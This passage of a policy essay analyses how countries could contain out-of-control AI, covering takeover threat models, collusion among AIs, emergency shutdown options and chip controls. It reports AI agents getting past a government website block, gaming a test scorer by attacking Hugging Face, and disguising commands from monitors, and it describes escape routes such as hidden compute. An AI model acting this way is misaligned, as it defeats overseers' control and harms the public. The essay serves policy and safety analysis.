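Disconnecting a waterworks keeps attackers away from the pumps, but they can still look for another way to do harm. If the attacker is an out-of-control AI, somebody has to find it and shut it down, or keep it from gaining power. People might do this with AI systems they still control. The world could then tolerate some failures, as long as the controlled systems were stronger than the out-of-control ones. But a single failure anywhere would be enough for disaster if one out-of-control AI could overcome all the others, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence.

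*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* points out that if we could stop a superintelligence at the moment it tried to do harm, people would be protected whether it had escaped or was obeying a rogue state or a company trying to seize power. Even open-weight models would no longer threaten humanity's survival.

Kokotajlo takes a middle position in this dispute, that only the most powerful AIs have to be trustworthy. If he is right, a careless laboratory two years behind the leader might do limited damage, but the same carelessness at the leading laboratory could kill everyone. He would still prefer international regulation to relying on a trustworthy leader, because he thinks AI generally favours attackers.

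### Copying the other side's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano gave a reason to expect that well-controlled AI could compete with out-of-control AI, building on an argument by the researcher Jessica Taylor.

1. Suppose an out-of-control AI holds 1 per cent of the world's resources, and people whose AIs obey them hold the other 99 per cent.
2. Divide those people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the out-of-control AI.
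3. Suppose each group can gain influence as effectively as the AI can.
4. By symmetry, each group should expect to end up with as much influence as the AI, so people should keep about 99 per cent of the total.

The third step is the strategy-stealing assumption. It holds that, for any strategy an out-of-control AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains them about as much influence, and they can decide later how to use it. If the AI makes a fortune trading shares, for example, an obedient AI can make the same trades and put the profits in its owner's account. People don't have to copy every move, because, as Christiano notes, a majority can often stop a minority from doing something harmful.

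He thinks the assumption is close enough to the truth to be useful, though not strictly true, and he lists eleven ways it could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people might learn to build powerful AI without learning to make it obey them. The 99 groups would then have no AI they could rely on to copy the strategy, so his argument doesn't apply if every developer fails to control its AI.

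Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, commented on Christiano's essay that he was unsure how people would come to hold 99 per cent of the resources in a world with out-of-control AI. He thought this could happen if they had mostly solved the control problem but somebody still created an out-of-control AI by accident or out of malice. That is close to the case that worried Michael Barrett, in which most countries are careful and one is not.

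An obedient AI may also be at a disadvantage. In his objections to the essay, Wei Dai argued that people may not understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its owner even when the owner is wrong would then do worse than one that answers to nobody. A government could reduce this disadvantage by letting its AI act without approval, but it would give up some of the control that made the system safe.

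### A country that has to keep its people alive

Several of Christiano's other failures are more serious for a country than for an AI, because a country has a population to protect. People need air, food and water, so an AI can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague. The government can't copy this strategy, since a plague would kill its own citizens and leave the AI unharmed. The AI is vulnerable too, because it needs electricity, chips and, until robots can do the work, people to repair its machines. But attacking the power grid to cut off an AI's electricity would also shut down hospitals.

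Threats can work even for a side with very few resources. Christiano imagines a world in which 99 per cent of the powerful agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another. The small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything. The majority can't usefully make the same threat, because it would be threatening to destroy what it already has. He has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but he can imagine it being a big one.

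Persuasion is another weak point. An obedient AI does whatever its owner wants, so an attacker can get around it by changing what the owner wants. A cabinet could protect itself by allowing contact with outsiders only under tightly controlled conditions, but it would then find governing hard. Christiano expects people to accept physical isolation from something frightening more readily than isolation from each other.

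Governments also have to spend most of their resources on other things. Suppose the AI devotes all of its 1 per cent of resources to the struggle, while people devote only a tenth of their 99 per cent. The AI would then account for about 9 per cent of the total effort. If people devoted half of their resources, as governments have sometimes done in major wars, the AI's share would fall to about 2 per cent.

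A single country is in a weaker position than humanity as a whole. By this argument, a group can match rivals of its own size, but Christiano states that a minority can't copy a majority's strategies in the same way. Tavaria, with perhaps a ten-thousandth of the world's resources, could not contain an AI that held 1 per cent. It would need help from a much larger country, which might protect its own cities first. Tavaria would therefore depend heavily on a few powerful governments, though it would no longer have to worry about every careless one.

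### How large a lead, and who has it

Davidson thought defenders could still succeed if they were six months behind the leading AI, but Kokotajlo disagreed. He feared that a more powerful AI might come up with a plan the defenders hadn't thought of, or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was rapidly improving itself. But at least one of those companies would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of making one to put a company more than three months behind.

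In the earlier example of accelerating growth, a six-month lead made a developer 2.8 times as powerful as its rival after 21 months. A three-month lead would make it only twice as powerful. If each further doubling took half as long as the one before, both gaps would keep widening.

A careful country that starts ahead of a careless one will finish first only if its lead is longer than the extra time it spends making its AI trustworthy. If it is six months ahead and the extra work takes four months, it finishes two months before the careless country. If the work takes eight months, the careless country finishes two months earlier, with a system that may not obey anyone. In that case, an agreement that slowed the careless country by three months would let the careful one finish a month earlier, so even weak export controls might matter a great deal when the race is close.

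Davidson was less worried because the years an attacker needs to build factories and robots would also give its opponents time to build physical defences. He concluded that the world should worry much less about a future in which only one laboratory learns to control its AI, and should be wary of merging all AI development into a single project. In effect, he treated control as close to a best-shot good.

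But some attacks need no new factories. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, describe a "blitz" by an AI that is very good at hacking but not necessarily superintelligent. It might disable power grids and banks, sabotage nuclear reactors, get somebody to make a known pathogen, or blackmail people into working for it. (They say AI helped write parts of the essay.) The AI might attack early because it expected its developers to delete it, and defenders would have only the defenses they had already installed.

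Barten and Martin add that strong defences in most fields may not help if one weak field is enough for a takeover. An AI kept out of every bank and power station could still take over if it gained control of a single weapon of mass destruction and used it to threaten everyone. They conclude that it remains uncertain whether attack or defence has the advantage, so the world could still face an existential threat even after researchers learn to make AI obey.

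### Access to compute

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs wouldn't have to be cleverer than people to defeat them, because there could be enough of them. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

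Those figures describe the developer's own chips, and an AI that had escaped might have far fewer. One copy of Moonshot's Kimi K3 would fit on about 18 H100s. If both AIs were about that size, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could hold about 55 copies, while a company with 500,000 could hold nearly 28,000. Each copy can work on many tasks at once, but this applies to both sides, so the well-controlled copies would still outnumber the hidden ones by 500 to one. Christiano's argument depends on this kind of imbalance.

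Containment might not last. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could recruit people, by threats, deception or genuine promises, to rent servers and buy property for them. Because the servers would officially belong to people, the authorities would have trouble telling them from those of any other business. AIs could also stay on a company's machines and appear to be doing the company's work. Once they had a base that people hesitated to attack, they could expand it.

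Accounting for a country's chips, as inspectors under the MIRI agreement are supposed to do, would make all of this harder. A country like Tavaria, with four inspectors, would be a good base for an out-of-control AI. But having many copies matters less if the attack takes little work. Designing a pathogen might need only a few of the 55 copies, and the other side's 28,000 would have to discover the plan before somebody carried it out.

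### Whether several out-of-control AIs would cooperate

Losses of control in several countries could add up to a large threat even if each was small. If ten careless countries each lost control of an AI with 3 per cent of the world's computing power, none of those AIs alone would be a match for the systems running on the remaining 70 per cent. But together they would have 30 per cent, and they would be stronger still if some of the supposedly well-controlled systems joined them. Karnofsky thinks a balance of power among many AIs gives little protection if the AIs' goals differ from people's and they are willing to work together.

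Davidson supported his idea that one AI might inform on the others by comparing AIs planning a takeover to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after destroying the rule of law. Other AIs have little reason to trust the promises of an AI that intends to break the law and lie to people. A small reward might also be enough to persuade an AI to inform, if it valued each extra unit of resources less than the one before.

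Finnveden supported offering such deals but doubted that they would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the AIs to make sure each kept some bargaining power afterward, so they wouldn't need to trust promises. Even if a generous offer would prevent a takeover, he thought people were less than 50 per cent likely to make it. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter on Kokotajlo's post, argued that people couldn't enforce a deal with a superintelligence or check that it was keeping its side, so it would betray them as soon as they stopped being useful.

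Ruthenis's objection is strong against a superintelligence but much weaker against systems of roughly human ability, because experts can still examine their work. Davidson thought people might find plain evidence of a plot, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of a company's computers. Deals are therefore most likely to help early, when a careless country is also least likely to admit that it has lost control of an AI.

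### Two failures in 2026

Recent incidents provide more evidence about AI's competence than about any of these contests. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when an Australian government website blocked its access to some information. The agent found a way around the block, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reports that it opened public and non-public files on a portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

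The damage was slight. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But the danger came unintentionally from a leading company in a friendly country, so a treaty with America's rivals would have made no difference. Australia could, however, replace the old portal, and its minister for government services asked for the data to be moved to a better-protected site.

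Australia also learned of the breach very late, twelve weeks after it happened. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's agent hacked into an Australian government website*, OpenAI reported it on 10 September by emailing a general government address that officials checked once a day. The responsible minister heard on 17 September. If an escaped AI doubled its computing power every two weeks, a rate invented for illustration, it would have 64 times as much after twelve weeks.

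The July attack on Hugging Face was much larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how it began. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but they all obtained software from the same internal store, and some discovered that they could leave messages there. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and more than half of them later joined the attack.

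Hundreds of agents attacked another company, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already worked out the secret codes that would have counted as success, but they held back from using them because they believed the scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated. This belief was part of the reason for the attack, but METR understands that OpenAI had never switched on such a check.

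Two findings bear on whether people could contain something worse. Some agents cooperated by taking part in experiments that might cause them to fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group, although all the agents came from one developer. Agents also learned to disguise some of the commands they ran, and METR found small-scale disguises in roughly 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. A company that relies on such records to supervise its AI could miss the behaviour it most needs to detect.

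iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI discovered the attack well after others had contained the threat and alerted the FBI. Hugging Face, the target, had detected the intrusion on its own systems. In this case, the target's defences worked better than prevention at the source, though the agents were pursuing a high score rather than power.

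Nothing in either incident suggests that an AI was trying to take over a country or kill anyone. METR describes the attack as winding down after many of the agents' runs ended, which would not happen to a system that had copied itself onto machines elsewhere. The investigators also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants future inquiries to answer, including whether agents would have been willing to do something more severe in other circumstances. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. That it may be the last is a guess, but the incidents show that a leading developer can lose track of its own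 systems for days or weeks, and a country with fewer experts would probably do no better.

### Emergency responses across borders

When an AI escapes abroad, the simplest response is for the developer or its government to turn off the machines running it. Axios's *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) explains that no single switch exists, because advanced systems run across many computers. Companies are instead trying to build layers of tools that detect suspicious agents, stop them and cut off the resources they use.

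A study from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that governments and companies had no shared way of recognising a loss of control and no clear threshold for declaring an emergency. It warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Among other measures, it recommends that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

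If the host government can't or won't act, other defenders face legal limits that the out-of-control AI can ignore. Barten and Martin compare the forms a defensive AI might take. A private security company's AI might have little right to act beyond its clients' own computers. A police AI could act only in its own country, and only after the other system had broken the law. An army or a secret service could act abroad, but the other country might treat the operation as an act of war. The out-of-control system's owner might also insist that it was harmless. A defensive AI strong enough to win could still have to wait for permission while the other system spread.

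Michael Vermeer of RAND examined three responses to the worst case that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. One is a nuclear explosion far above the ground, which would produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. 112.ua's *How to Stop a Rampant AI* describes the other two as shutting down parts of the internet and creating a "killer hunter" AI to destroy the hostile one. Vermeer found significant limitations and risks in all three.

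The table sets these beside some less drastic measures and considers how far each would depend on other countries in practice.

| Response | What it would need from others |
|---|---|
| Cut the power to the data centre where the AI runs | The host government's help, unless somebody attacks the site |
| Disconnect one country from the internet | Nothing, but copies abroad and copies already inside the country keep running |
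| Shut down the internet worldwide | Help from network operators in most countries, or attacks on their systems |
| Send a hunter AI after the hostile one | Permission to enter computers abroad, or a willingness to break in |
| Cause electromagnetic pulses | No permission, but restraint from nuclear powers that might mistake the launch for an attack |
| Switch off AI chips remotely, as Buterin proposes | Manufacturers who built the switch into the chips beforehand, and the bodies that control it |

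An electromagnetic pulse would need the least cooperation but do the most harm to the people it was meant to save. In 1962 an American nuclear test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out street lights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. A pulse strong enough to stop data centres could also stop water pumps and hospital equipment, while some well-shielded servers might keep running. Disconnecting one country from the internet would be far less destructive. Egypt's government cut off most of its country's internet for several days in 2011. Like closing a border during a pandemic, disconnection would work best before the danger arrived.

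Other governments would also have to believe that the AI was the culprit. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who was responsible before they could shape an international response. If the attack came from Chinese computers, for example, an American president would have to decide whether China had ordered it or had lost control of a system and needed help.

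China's AI Safety Governance Framework acknowledges that an AI might escape its creators' control, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), which suggests building on the emergency management system that China has developed since the early 2000s. The incident channel with the United States could carry a warning, but a warning is useful only if somebody can act on it. The two governments could agree in advance which officials may order a data centre to shut down and what evidence they need. Otherwise, they would have to settle both points while the AI was spreading.

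## How long dangerous capability can be kept from other countries

The fewer countries that can build a dangerous AI, the fewer governments have to agree on how to shut one down. For now only a few countries can build one, mainly because very few companies can make the chips that the strongest models need.

### Where AI chips come from

The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a supply chain in which a handful of companies, and sometimes only one, can do each step.

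1. **Design.** American companies design the vast majority of AI chips. Nvidia alone accounts for over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Google and Amazon supply much of the rest.
2. **Lithography.** A machine uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the circuits on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes these machines.
3. **Fabrication.** TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses them to make almost every leading AI chip, in only a couple of plants.
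4. **Memory.** Each processor needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate this market.

A country that lost access to any of these suppliers would have to learn to do that supplier's work itself.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that, since 2022, 72 per cent of the computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China made itself. The remaining 18 per cent is in other countries. The Federal Reserve (2026) cautions that data on Chinese computing clusters include only verified systems, so China may have more computing power than the totals show.

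### Chinese chips and smuggled ones

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, is trying to bring the whole chipmaking process in-house. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, it has bought more than $9 billion of chipmaking tools and created a company to copy foreign tools. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

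Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had only Chinese memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts the figure at 4 per cent for 2026 and 2 per cent for 2027, even on very generous assumptions about Huawei's production. The percentage falls because Nvidia's output is growing faster than Huawei's.

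The consultancy Futurum is more optimistic about China. In *Escape Velocity*, it says the Chinese company CXMT is now shipping the kind of memory that SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024, which would put China one generation behind. Both views could be right, because Futurum describes how advanced the memory is, while Epoch AI estimates how much of it there will be. Epoch AI also expects the shortage to ease by 2030.

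How Huawei's output compares with Nvidia's matters a great deal for an economic or military race, but much less for whether China can build one dangerous system. According to a leaked transcript described by Tech Buzz China, DeepSeek's founder said his company had been allotted about 16,000 Huawei chips, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer ones. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, even 4,000 of the older H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than ten months. That is a hundred times the level MIRI's agreement would ban.

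Smuggling adds far more than that. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power. Epoch AI used evidence about how chips leave legitimate supply chains and about how many are for sale inside China. Every smuggled chip passes through both stages, so the two totals should roughly agree, and they overlap substantially. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

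The width of the range is a problem for a coalition. The high and low estimates differ by 1.3 million chips, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 10,000 chips for four months. A smaller country could smuggle in enough chips for such a run without visibly changing the statistics.

### Renting instead of owning

A developer doesn't need to own chips or keep them in its own country. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that customers can use many large clusters remotely. Buying 10,000 H100s would have cost about $310 million in 2025. Renting them for four months, at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour, would cost less than $60 million.

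Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, at least while the market is concentrated. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The US government can order them to check who their customers are, wherever the data centre is, and in November 2026 it restricted China's use of chips rented abroad. A provider will also notice a customer who wants 10,000 chips for four months, though it has little reason to notice one who wants 40.

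### Training with fewer chips

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same capability with less compute every year, so forty chips could one day be enough to develop dangerous capabilities. Researchers agree that this improvement is fast, but their estimates of the rate differ enormously.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on one scale of capability, using their scores on 38 standard tests. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F in this way:

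C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168. For C to stay the same, ln F must fall by 0.297/0.168 a year, so the compute needed shrinks each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

The weak point is k, the yearly improvement factor, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The estimate is 4 for Llama 2 and 20 for Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1 (no improvement) to 50. When they looked at the most efficiently trained models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

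MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the compute others need to reach a capability falls once someone has shown that it is possible. For each level of capability, the analysis tracks the least compute that any model had used to reach it. The median reduction was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was nearly 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold, because some trend lines rest on only a few models. Taking other research into account, the author expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure would lie between 2 and 200.

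Rohin Shah, who also worked on the Rosetta Stone paper, objected in the comments on the full post that such scattered results showed the method was unreliable. He thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on the tests and newer "reasoning" models move some of the computing from training to use. But he agreed that threefold was too low, and he forecast a 13-fold fall in a year for one level of capability.

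The table follows a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, somewhat more than Epoch AI's rough estimate for GPT-5. It uses the chip speed Scher and colleagues assume and holds the rate of improvement constant. The last column refers to the largest cluster an owner could keep undeclared under the MIRI agreement.

| Improvement per year | Operations needed after five years | H100s needed for a four-month run | Years until 16 H100s could do it within a year |
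|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ | 9,600 | Never |
| 2 times | 3 × 10²⁴ | 300 | 7.6 |
| 3 times | 4 × 10²³ | 40 | 4.8 |
| 6 times | 1.3 × 10²² | About 1 | 3.0 |
| 20 times | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1, for nine hours | 1.8 |

If efficiency improves threefold a year, work that takes about $300 million of hardware today will take 40 chips in five years, worth $1.2 million, which a university could afford. If it improves sixfold a year, a single $31,000 chip could by then do the work in about five months.

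The last row is hard to believe, and a rate measured over two years may well not last for five. There are also reasons to expect slower progress in a country that others had cut off. Some of the measured gains come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. A country with no access to the stronger model can't do this. Other gains are larger for developers with more compute. In one set of experiments, a modern design needed 6 times less compute than an older one in a tiny training run, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as big.

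The same Epoch AI essay's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a rogue state with few chips would need many years of its own research to cancel out a coalition's advantage. That is plausible if the coalition has stopped its own developers from improving and publishing their methods. If it restricts only chips, outsiders will benefit from everyone else's research.

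### Published models and stolen ones

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can get the same capability without training their own model. Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI compared open-weight models with the best closed ones between January and May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. On average, the best open-weight model was four months behind. They counted it as having caught up when the closed model was no longer significantly better. When they required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag was six months. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, the average lag was three months.

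The true lag is probably longer. Edwards and Emberson note that open-weight models do worse on tests whose questions are private, and that companies sometimes hold back their most capable closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on 17 tests, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, and that the gap had grown since January 2025. Epoch AI estimates a similar lag of 6 to 7 months for hacking.

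Even a ten-month lag is short, given that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. Chip controls probably limit how many copies of a model Chinese companies can run and how many experiments they can try, but they have not kept Chinese developers years behind.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so that level of capability can no longer be kept from other countries. Copies may exist in any country, and users can retrain them to remove the developer's safeguards. A country that could never have trained Kimi K3 can still run it. It can also distil the model or use it to generate training data, which makes the next level of capability easier to reach. A coalition that controls chips can still limit how many copies outsiders run, but a single copy may be enough to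 advise someone on making a pathogen.

Theft has the same effect, except that at first only the thief has the model. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want governments to help protect the parameters of the strongest systems from insiders as well as hackers. Kimi K3's parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a fast office connection in about three hours. Theft is also harder to count than smuggling, because the owner still has the original file and no customs record shows that a copy has left.

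### Delay and prevention

Chip controls, export bans and secrecy can all postpone the day when another country gets a capability. They prevent it only if that day never comes. A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose a capability takes B times as much computing power as a country has. Efficiency improves by a factor r each year, and the country's stock of chips changes by a factor g. The wait, in years, is then

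T = ln B / ln(rg).

A country with a hundredth of the necessary chips would wait 4.2 years if efficiency tripled annually and its stock stayed the same. If smuggling or domestic factories doubled its stock each year, the wait would be 2.6 years. The MIRI team points out that chips also wear out. If a fifth of them failed each year and the country got no new ones, the wait would be 5.3 years.

The wait is infinite only if rg is 1 or less, meaning that efficiency improves no faster than the chips decay. To prevent dangerous capability rather than just delay it, a coalition would therefore have to stop both the supply of chips and almost all useful research indefinitely. MIRI's agreement would restrict both.

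The value of a delay depends on what a country can finish in that time. In a few months, it could install software fixes on most machines if its agencies are quick. In three or four years, it could make DNA screening compulsory, stockpile medicine and teach waterworks staff to run the pumps by hand, though most of its old control equipment would probably still be in use. Nobody has a proven local defence against mirror life or a superintelligence, so a delay helps there only if researchers use the time to find one or governments use it to bring more countries into an agreement.

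### When a coalition has to include nearly everyone

An agreement must cover more countries as the necessary hardware shrinks. The table starts from a capability that needs 10,000 H100s for four months today, and uses Scher and colleagues' judgements about which clusters investigators could find.

| H100s needed | Years from now, at 3 times and 6 times a year | Could investigators find the cluster? | Who would have to take part |
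|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Now | Probably | Chip suppliers and every country with large data centres |
| 1,000 | 2.1 and 1.3 | Uncertain | Every country with a medium-sized data centre |
| 100 | 4.2 and 2.6 | With difficulty | Nearly every country |

Even the first row requires cooperation from countries other than the United States and China. The 18 per cent of computing power located elsewhere is about 3 million H100-equivalents, enough for some 300 such runs at once. American companies own part of it, which gives Washington a way to control how that part is used, but controlling the rest would require the host governments' cooperation.

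By the last row, denying chips to a few hostile governments would no longer be enough. Every government, including Tavaria's, would have to watch for small clusters on its own territory. Superintelligence would then raise the same policing problem as Bostrom's pathogen. A coalition that began today with only the main chip countries might have about two to seven years to bring in the rest, depending on the rate of improvement.

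A country could keep a dangerous capability from others for longer if that capability is far beyond today's models. Suppose training a superintelligence would take 10²⁹ operations with current methods. A four-month training run would need nearly 10 million H100s, more than half of the world's stock. 100 chips would be enough after about 10 years if training methods became three times as efficient each year, or after about 6 if they became six times as efficient. Nobody knows how many operations would really be needed. Somebody could also end the wait at once by publishing, leaking or stealing a finished model.

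Recruiting countries takes time too. China and France, which already had nuclear weapons, did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, 22 years after it came into force. An AI coalition that grew as slowly would still lack important members by the time almost anyone could afford the hardware.
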